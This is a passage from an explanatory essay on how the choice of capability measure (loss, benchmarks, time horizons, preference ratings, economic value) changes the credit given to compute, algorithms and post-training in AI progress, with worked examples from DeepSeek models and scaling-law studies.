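# How the choice of capability measure changes the credit given to compute, algorithms and post-training

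## The inputs to AI progress and the measures used to divide the credit

AI models have improved quickly since the late 2010s, and forecasters, regulators and developers want to know why. A common way to answer is with an attribution, which divides a measured gain among larger training runs, better algorithms and data, and the extra training that turns a raw model into a product. An attribution always depends on the quantity used to measure capability, and analysts who pick different measures can reach quite different attributions for the same models.

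Two successive generations of language models show the kind of progress for which credit is divided among the inputs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its successor, which comes in a smaller version, Flash, and a larger one, Pro. The table compares the models before post-training, with scores in percent. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models use only some of them, called active parameters, to process each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

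| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | at least 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP, estimate) | at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
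| BigCodeBench (longer programs) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

The compute row uses the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The figure for V3.2 is a lower bound because that model was developed through further training from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with at most about three quarters of the compute, so something other than compute must explain at least part of the gain. DeepSeek credits architecture, data quality and training technique together. V4-Pro had all of these and up to three times the compute of V3.2, and how much of its lead is due to compute depends on the test. On SimpleQA Verified, nearly the whole gain appears only in the larger model, which suggests that scale explains most of it. On MMLU, V4-Pro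 leads V3.2 by 2.3 points, and Flash already leads by 0.9. On BigCodeBench, there is no gain to attribute because V4-Pro scored lower than V3.2.

### The inputs

Pretraining is the first and usually longest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it includes post-training.

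Algorithms and data determine how much a model learns from those operations. V4 has a more efficient way of handling long texts and a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters at each step. DeepSeek also filtered its web text more strictly. Training on more text counts as an increase in compute, while using better text counts as an improvement in data.

Post-training is all later training of the pretrained model, or base model. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; training on human preferences; and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For V4, DeepSeek post-trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them.

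Scaffolding is the software around a trained model (tools, memory, loops, prompts) that lets the model act in several steps. For its coding tests, for example, DeepSeek gave V4 a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps.

The last input is the compute a model uses when answering a question, to write out its reasoning first or to make extra attempts at the same problem. A developer can spread the cost of training over all later use, but reasoning costs money again with every question, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out.

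Researchers do not always draw these lines in the same places. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses "post-training enhancements" for tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and generating data for fine-tuning. Under the definitions above, much of that counts as scaffolding or answering-time compute.

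### Where the borders blur

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate the contribution of compute from that of post-training. DeepSeek used about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours for post-training, less than 0.2 percent, so including them barely changes the total. By contrast, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model and used more compute for post-training than had been used to train the base model. Cursor reports that the resulting model was much better at coding. An analyst could correctly credit that gain to either post-training or compute.

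Post-training's share of training compute also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or dollars. Reinforcement learning generates a lot of text, which uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so post-training's share is larger in dollars than in FLOP.

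Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, create a different accounting problem. Analysts normally count only the training run of the model that does the learning. Epoch AI explains in an essay on software progress that the teacher's uncounted compute then shows up as an apparent gain in efficiency. V3's 5,000 hours are an example, because in that stage DeepSeek distilled reasoning skill from its separate R1 models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a teacher's compute should count but leaves it open.

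Pretraining data and post-training also overlap. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an account of training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek notes that its base model had already seen a lot of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select and strengthen the good ones. With V4, DeepSeek added agentic data, which covers tasks that require several steps and tools, before post-training began. If V4 handles tools well, the credit could go to both data and post-training. Even if the two inputs could be clearly separated, their effects would still depend on each other. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed.

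Reasoning at answering time is another input. On the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics contest, V4-Pro got 31.7 percent right when it answered directly and 95.2 percent at its highest reasoning effort, with the same parameters. The gain required both the extra reasoning tokens and post-training, in which DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning with different length penalties to prepare the model for each level of effort.

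### Five families of measure

Pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability a model gives to the true next token in held-out text, which is text not used in training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the true token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Some benchmarks allow several attempts and are often scored by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combine many benchmarks into one number per model.

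For preference ratings, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, usually without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical procedure can turn many such choices into ratings like those used in chess. DeepSeek ran a small comparison of this kind on 30 Chinese office tasks, and its V4-Pro model won or tied 63 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

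A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series. Because the model has to act in many steps, the result reflects both the model and its scaffolding.

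Economic value covers what customers pay for a model, the working time it saves them and the value of what they produce with it. It comes closer to everyday usefulness than any other family of measures, but it also depends on prices, marketing and habit, so it is hard to trace back to a training run. Test scores cannot simply be used in its place, because they may not match how a system performs in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap" between results on pre-release tests and a system's real-world usefulness or danger.

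### Two ways of stating an attribution

An attribution can give each input a percentage of the gain. Suppose an old model scores 40 on some test. A larger training run alone would raise the score to 52, better software alone would raise it to 46, and both together raise it to 70. Compute gets 12 of the 30 points if an analyst adds it first and 24 if the analyst adds it last. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) avoids having to choose an order by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example, compute gets 18 points, or 60 percent, and software gets 12 points, or 40 percent.

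The alternative is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to rise, without an improvement, to match the performance reached with it. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common currency for results in different units, such as accuracy on a mathematics test and perplexity on a body of text. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
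2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need in order to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If C′ is five times C, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues warn that this number holds for only one family of models, because performance rises with compute differently in each family. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute. Learning to use a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else, while more pretraining tends to help nearly everywhere. The direction of the comparison may also affect the result. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* asks whether scaling 2020 algorithms up to the performance of 2024 algorithms gives the same factor as scaling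 the 2024 algorithms down, and notes that there is little experimental evidence either way.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency factor. Suppose an old model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its successor took 10²⁶, with software whose compute-equivalent gain over the old software is 5. The successor's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times that of the old model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which can be divided into shares. The tenfold growth in compute accounts for 59 percent of the 50-fold rise, and software accounts for 41 percent. If compute had grown a hundredfold with the same software, software's share would have been 26 percent. A percentage share therefore depends on how fast the other inputs grew, which is a good reason to report both the multiplier and the share, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does.

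Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whether from algorithms, data or post-training. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Progress can also be measured as the yearly rise in capability at a fixed compute budget, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Post-training is sometimes treated as a separate factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies pretraining efficiency gains by a post-training factor, although that factor is an informal estimate by the developer Anthropic.

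This arithmetic assumes that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this for some of the most important innovations, whose benefit appears to grow with the size of the training run. It adds that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older algorithm is used as the reference. Distillation also fits the assumption poorly, because it lets a developer reproduce an existing model's abilities cheaply but, as Epoch AI observes, not exceed those of the largest model the developer has trained.

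### The claim about post-training

A common view among people who follow the field is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability to predict text, as measured by loss, while post-training accounts for most of what has made recent models useful.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis go much further. They claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so that post-training and larger reinforcement learning runs alone drove 18 months of gains. This is an outside firm's claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI used better post-training to surpass GPT-4.5 with a model that took less training compute, but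 its compute figures are likewise outside estimates.

These statements leave the claim partly undefined. The safety report groups post-training with the compute used when a model answers, while the SemiAnalysis version groups it with the compute used for reinforcement learning. "Usefulness" is equally vague. It could mean benchmark accuracy, preference ratings, time horizons or revenue, and post-training might account for most of the gains on some of these but not others.

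## Why changing the measure changes the shares

Post-training can account for a large share of the gain on one measure and a small share on another for two reasons, which people often confuse. The measures may express the same progress in different units, in which case analysts who use different measures still agree about what happened. Or the measures may test different abilities, some of which improve much more with post-training than others. In that case, the difference in shares may show that post-training improves a different mix of abilities than extra compute does.

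### The same progress in different units

Suppose that better software does nothing except make training compute go further. Capability then depends on a single quantity, effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the score on some measure, C is training compute, and A is software efficiency, which includes post-training. F turns effective compute into a score and can have any shape, as long as more effective compute always produces a higher score. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this model to time horizons and assumes only that F is smooth enough to have a slope.

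Under this model, every measure gives the same estimate of the improvement in A. Let C′ be the compute that the old software, with efficiency A₀, would need to match a new model with efficiency A₁ and compute C. The scores match when F(A₀ × C′) = F(A₁ × C). Because F always rises, this happens only when A₀ × C′ = A₁ × C, so the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, equals A₁/A₀. This ratio doesn't depend on F, so an analyst who measures capability in minutes would find the same gain as one who uses exam marks.

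Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Their simple example is the training time needed to reach the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report that algorithmic progress cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Calculating this figure requires choosing a level of capability, but not a unit for measuring it.

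The same holds for rates of growth. From the equation above, Whitfill and colleagues derive

growth of Y = elasticity × (growth of C + growth of A)

where the elasticity is the percentage change in the measure when training compute rises by one percent and all else stays fixed. Rearranging gives

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ elasticity) − growth of C

Software progress is therefore a residual, the part of the gain left after subtracting the estimated effect of compute. If an analyst replaced the time horizon with its square, the growth of Y and the elasticity would both double, and the residual would stay the same. The residual is still very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The elasticity came from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

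Percentage shares do depend on F. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 10 minutes, more compute multiplies the horizon by 4, and post-training multiplies it by 4 again, to 160 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, each input supplies two of the four doublings, so the shares are 50/50. In minutes, the total gain is 150, and the shares depend on which input is counted first. An analyst who starts with compute credits it with the rise from 10 to 40 minutes, which is 20 percent of the gain, and credits post-training with the other 80 percent. Starting with post-training reverses these shares.

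Another possible measure for the same models is their success rate on tasks of a particular length. If, for simplicity, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length, a model with a 40-minute horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a 10-minute task, or an 80 percent chance of success.

| Scale | Old model | After one input | After both | Share of the input counted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
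| Minutes of horizon | 10 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Doublings of horizon | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Success on 10-minute tasks | 50% | 80% | 94% | 68% |
| Success on 160-minute tasks | 6% | 20% | 50% | 32% |

Counting an input first lowers its share when capability is measured in minutes, but raises it when the measure is success on short tasks, where the first input leaves the second little room to help. Shapley values, which average over the two orders, would give 50/50 in every row, but only because the two inputs are equally strong. If compute multiplied the horizon by 100 and post-training by 10, compute's Shapley share would be 67 percent on the logarithmic scale and 55 percent in minutes.

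Published attributions also mix scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that compute supplied slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. It also uses Shapley values to divide up reductions in perplexity, and attributes 60 to 95 percent of those reductions to compute. The difference in scale may not explain the whole gap between these shares, because the Shapley calculation compares particular pairs of models, some from as early as 2012.

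Researchers usually choose a measure because it ranks models correctly, and they rarely check whether the distances between its scores mean anything. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on those distances by comparing a developer whose spending on training compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat. Both benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, so the gap between their models comes from the extra spending. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both models approach the same limit. If the measure is the time horizon, the gap keeps growing. The paper illustrates this by converting a single trend in time horizons into success rates on tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours.

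The right scale depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues describe one software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer failures between checks, and another who wants to hand over the longest task possible at a tolerable failure rate. Extra compute helps the first engineer less and less as success approaches 100 percent, but the second continues to benefit. The two could therefore use the same models and correctly assign different shares of the credit to compute.

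### Tests of different abilities

The other cause of disagreement would remain even if all analysts used the same scale. Suppose a test score rises by a points for every tenfold increase in compute and by b points with post-training. A developer would need b/a tenfold increases to gain b points from compute alone, so the compute-equivalent gain of post-training is 10^(b/a). The figures in this table are invented.

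| | Knowledge test | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold compute (a) | 15 | 5 |
| Points from post-training (b) | 3 | 20 |
| Compute-equivalent gain of post-training | 1.6 | 10,000 |
| Post-training's share when compute also grows tenfold | 17% | 80% |

The gains in this example add up, so the order in which they are counted does not affect the shares. Relabelling the scores would not make the two tests agree either, because the tests can rank the same models differently. A base model with 100 times the compute of a post-trained model scores higher on the knowledge test, where it gains 30 points from the extra compute and the post-trained model gains 3 from post-training. On the instruction test, the base model gains 10 points and the post-trained model gains 20, so the post-trained model scores higher. If capability depended only on effective compute, A × C, the model with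 more of it would score higher on both tests.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is a real case with a similar pattern. OpenAI post-trained it with instruction tuning and then on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this post-training improved instruction following as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 3,900 would have. On some other language benchmarks, the equivalent multiple was more than 130, and on many benchmarks there was no gain. The post-training used about 0.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

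Smaller differences need more care because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, and many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. On question-answering benchmarks, it outperformed OPT, which used about 7 times as much. These results imply gains above 20 and above 7, but the true gain could be 30 on both sets of tests. Such bounds can hardly explain the differences for InstructGPT, a single post-trained model whose gains range from thousands to nothing.

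If the compute-equivalent gains on two measures still differ after an analyst has allowed for noise and for differences between the samples of models, then post-training is not interchangeable with compute. There is then no single A to estimate, and no single share of "capability" that belongs to post-training. Averaging the tests gives one share, but it depends on the weights. Post-training's share is 53 percent with equal weights on the two invented tests, and 33 percent with four fifths of the weight on knowledge. Anyone who builds a composite index makes this kind of choice when selecting the benchmarks.

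Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which AI systems use to optimise algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. They think better algorithms may improve the narrow capabilities much more than the broad ones. If so, an attribution based on research benchmarks would give software too much credit for economic effects.

Estimates can vary even within one test. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites earlier work on image recognition in which the time algorithms took to halve the required compute varied about tenfold depending on the performance threshold. If A multiplied compute equally at every scale and grew steadily, the choice of threshold would not matter. Some of the variation may be noise, since few models perform near any one threshold. Averaging over all thresholds reduces the noise but requires an assumption about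 the shape of F.

### What an attribution needs from its scale

A more radical objection is that no measure of AI capability has units that could support a percentage. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, makes this case about claims that AI progress is fast, slow or accelerating. Applied to attribution, the argument has four premises:

1. A percentage share is a ratio of two differences, such as the gain from compute divided by the whole gain.
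2. Such ratios have a fixed meaning only on an interval scale, where each unit is the same amount of the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is half as large as a rise from 20 to 40, and this remains true after conversion to Fahrenheit.
3. The existing measures of AI establish little more than an ordinal scale of capability, which puts models in order without fixing the distances between them.
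4. Any rescaling that preserves the order therefore fits what is known about equally well, and shares change under rescaling.

So a statement such as "post-training supplied 60 percent of the gain in capability" is neither true nor false, however good the data.

Premises 1 and 2 are simple arithmetic, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3. Lewis supports it by distinguishing two steps, from a score to what the test measures and from that to the capability people care about. Both steps can distort distances. A benchmark's designer decides how many easy and hard questions to include, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. A composite index depends on an assumed curve between capability and score. Pretraining loss measures prediction and time horizons measure human working time, both in exact units, but capability need not rise in proportion to either.

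The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* likewise treats most benchmark scores as useful for loosely ranking models and recording milestones, but not for judging slopes or measuring how far a model has come towards a goal as a fraction. A 20-point jump might mean that a model became much better at mathematics, or that it learned one technique that solved 60 similar problems. The post expresses fewer reservations about quantities with natural units, including time horizons, agents' profits and the time people save by using AI.

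Lewis accepts that people can roughly compare the sizes of gaps as well as put things in order. Most would agree, for instance, that the United States and North Korea are further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States. These rough comparisons are enough to rule out absurd rescalings, and they may justify saying that one input contributed much more than another. But Lewis thinks they fall far short of justifying treating the numbers as measurements.

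The objection also applies only to shares of capability in general. An analyst can avoid it by attributing a gain in minutes, dollars or correct answers, since each of these has equal units by definition. Lewis's own advice is to argue about specific indicators where possible. The conclusion is then narrower, because a share of the gain in minutes is not a share of the gain in usefulness, and the shares can still depend on the order in which contributions are counted.

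Several kinds of attribution claim need only the order of the models:

- **Lower bounds on compute-equivalent gain.** If a post-trained model outperforms a base model with 20 times the compute, and more compute always helps the base model, the gain exceeds 20. No rescaling can change this.
- **Compute-equivalent gains within the tested range.** The analyst only has to find a model without the improvement that performs equally well. If no such model is large enough, the analyst has to extend a fitted curve, and the result then depends on the assumed shape of F.
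- **Shares of the growth in effective compute.** These compare quantities of compute, so they need no scale of capability. They do still assume an equal multiplier at every scale. Lewis adds that ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable.
- **Which of two inputs contributed more on a given measure.** Suppose a model with only more compute outperforms a model with only better software. Compute then has the larger contribution whether the analyst counts each input first or counts each input last, and this holds on every rescaling.

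For example, in the earlier illustration of Shapley values, the score was 52 with more compute alone and 46 with better software alone. Compute therefore contributed more than software on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, but its 60 percent share applies only to points on that test.

Any percentage of a gain in general capability credited to compute, algorithms or post-training may no longer hold if the measure changes. The same is true of any statement that compute's percentage has risen or fallen over time. Those percentages could change simply because the models moved to a different part of a distorted scale.

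### Inputs that need each other

Credit is also hard to divide when a task requires both compute and post-training. Suppose a coding task needs a large base model that understands the program and post-training that teaches the model to use tools. A model that lacks either one succeeds 0 percent of the time, and a model with both succeeds 60 percent of the time. An analyst who adds the two inputs in sequence credits all 60 points to whichever was added second. An ablation, in which researchers remove each input separately from the full model, credits each with 60 points, so the shares add up to 200 percent. Shapley values average the credit over both orders and give each input 30 points, but this averaging would produce an even split for every task that fails without either input.

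In the horizon example, the order in which inputs were added stopped mattering on a logarithmic scale. No scale has that effect here, because every scale gives the three failing models the same score. Whichever input is added first therefore always appears to do nothing.

A model may pass a task only when it has both more compute and post-training, even if the two inputs are interchangeable. This would happen if the task required 16 times the old model's effective compute and each input supplied a factor of 4. To find out whether compute works only with post-training, a researcher would have to keep adding compute without it. If 16 times the compute is enough, post-training has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, but if no amount is enough, the gain has no finite value.

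There is evidence that the benefits of some inputs depend on others. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements become effective only in sufficiently large models, and that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more. They calculated each gain at the scale used in the original research and left open how it would change with more compute. A gain measured on a small model may therefore understate the gain for a large one.

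The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, raises the same issue for algorithms and compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7, with a confidence interval from 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is around 20 percent of the algorithmic gains over nine years. The paper adds that this could be an underestimate, because the transformer may also have given developers a productive way to use more compute. If so, part of the gain it attributes to compute would not have occurred without the transformer.

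*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two ways algorithms could improve. If capability plotted against the logarithm of training compute is a straight line, a better algorithm could shift the whole line up or make it steeper. The paper's main estimate assumes an upward shift. If the line becomes steeper instead, the benefit depends on the size of the training run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, developers who scaled up along the frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while progress for small developers was much closer to the pace of hardware improvement. The most important innovations may also look modest in small experiments, so a developer without much compute could overlook them.

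For the same reason, a share calculated while all inputs are growing may not reliably predict what happens when one stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues explain that when inputs are strong complements, a shortage of one reduces the elasticity of the result with respect to the others. For example, more capable AI systems would add less to AI research if researchers lacked the compute to run experiments.

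Compute can also help produce better software, so the credit for software progress could reasonably go to either software or compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Their accounting gives software its own growth rate, but in their model that growth ultimately comes from compute, and halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. When they add human researchers as another input, the reduction is about 45 percent instead of 50. This result follows from their assumption about experiments, which they acknowledge is contestable because it rules out rapid software progress without more compute.

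Historical data seldom settle such questions because developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs together. A cleaner test would train four models, using the old and new software at both small and large scale. DeepSeek's V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro are roughly three of these. The missing model would combine V3.2's software with V4-Pro's compute. Without it, it is unclear whether V4-Pro's large gain on SimpleQA Verified came from compute alone or from compute that only the new software could use well.

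## What pretraining loss registers and what it cannot

One of the best-known attributions of progress in language models uses pretraining loss as its measure and gives no credit to post-training. The researchers left post-training out on purpose, but they would have found little credit to give it anyway, because pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and post-training does little to improve that.

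The formal name is cross-entropy loss. For a held-out text of T tokens, the formula is

L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the model gave the true token one chance in a thousand, that token costs 6.9, ten times as much as a token with an even chance.

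Loss falls with scale along a regular curve. Hoffmann and colleagues published the most widely used version in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Researchers fit the other constants to data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and if a developer divides a compute budget C between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law in compute:

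L = E + k/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured an exponent γ of 0.093 in its small transformer runs, which means that ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the reducible loss (the part above E). Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.154, which implies a reduction of about 30 percent, with different text and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

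Loss became the standard measure largely because it is convenient. Held-out text already contains the correct answer to each prediction, so nobody has to write or grade test questions. Loss falls smoothly enough as training scales up that developers can fit a curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one. It also improves long before many test scores do. Researchers can use the same text for years, whereas Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks saturate too quickly to capture long-run trends.

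### A decomposition built on perplexity

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used the scaling law to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms. The researchers gathered more than 400 models with published or newly measured scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 (both taken from Wikipedia) or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Of these, 231 had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data that the analysis needed. Those 231 models dated from 2012 to 2023 and spanned eight orders of magnitude in compute.

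The researchers then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token go further every year:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. They put these effective quantities into the scaling law in place of N and D, and estimated the two growth rates along with the other constants. If a later model predicts text better than an earlier one with the same parameters and data, they in effect attribute the difference to algorithms. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed perplexity halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

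The preferred version of this model, out of around 90 tried, gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is software progress of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3-fold, with a range from 1.8-fold to about 6-fold.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Epoch AI, whose researchers led the work, describes the contribution of algorithms as roughly half that of compute, but on a logarithmic scale the algorithmic gain is about 70 percent as large as the compute gain. The Shapley values for perplexity credit algorithms with less, and their share falls over time. Algorithms account for 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to a 2016 one, but only 5 percent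 of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 a year later. The researchers think the most likely reason for the fall is that compute growth sped up, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

The paper acknowledges that the 22,000-fold figure extrapolates far beyond its data, in which no pair of models shows a gain close to that size. The method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text. And it assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods, although those with the most compute may also have had the best ones. A later review by Epoch AI reported that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The review kept the central estimate of 3-fold a year but, with updated data, widened the 95 percent interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

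The wider interval barely constrains how credit is divided between compute and algorithms. Compute grew about fourfold a year over the period, doubling roughly every six months. Algorithms supplied 23 percent of the growth in effective compute if software progress was 1.5-fold a year, 44 percent if it was 3-fold, and 75 percent if it was 64-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined what makes up the algorithmic share by testing innovations one at a time on small models. It found that most of them saved less than half the compute. The big exception was the move from the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended these curves to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold.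 Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla recipe, which uses more data and fewer parameters at large compute budgets.

If that is right, most of the credit for "algorithms" belongs to algorithms and compute jointly. But the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the 88 percent figure assumes the curves hold for several more orders of magnitude. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, so that conclusion is safer than the exact figure.

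### Why post-training barely shows

Loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the words a writer used. Pretraining raises that probability directly. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on good answers to requests, which are a small and unusual part of what people write. Training on human preferences and reinforcement learning move further from predicting human text, because they reward answers the model wrote itself. They don't reward the model for giving the right probability to the other things a person might have written.

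The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if one becomes more likely, others become less likely. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, half of all writers put "big" and half put "large". A base model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 there. Raters prefer answers with "large", and after post-training the model gives "large" 0.99 and "big" 0.01. Its average loss at that point rises to 2.31, and its perplexity rises from 2 to about 10, even though the sentences it writes are no worse and the raters think they are better.

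*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) tested how well base models and models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) predicted the next token in the same Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. The RLHF models predicted it less well. They put nearly all the probability on a single token, more than the base models did, both on the human-written text and on text they had generated themselves.

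*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the perplexity of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on the model's own answers to a set of toxic prompts. Lower perplexity here means that the model predicts its own answers better, and doesn't measure how well it predicts other people's writing. Perplexity was 7.10 for the base model, 6.32 after instruction tuning, and 6.25 or 6.15 after further training on preferences, depending on the method, so most of the narrowing came from instruction tuning. This is one small model on an odd set of prompts, and the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

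If post-training raises the loss, a base model trained with less compute could match the post-trained model's loss. The compute-equivalent gain is then below 1, which means post-training counts as a reduction in effective compute. On a test of instruction following, the same training could have a gain in the thousands, as InstructGPT's did.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture gains from scaffolding or reasoning at inference time. Researchers calculate it by having the model predict existing text, with no chance to work through a problem first, use a tool or try again.

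The first half of the common claim about post-training, that it has a minor effect on loss, is true almost by construction, because post-training, unlike pretraining, mostly doesn't aim to reduce loss on ordinary text. The small effect on loss is therefore very weak evidence of how much post-training adds to anything else. Loss would change by much the same amount whether post-training had made the model far more useful or merely more polite.

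The choice of held-out text matters too. Instruction tuning would probably lower the loss on a collection of good answers to questions, because it trains on that kind of text. But that loss is not what people usually mean by pretraining loss.

### Losses on different texts and tokens

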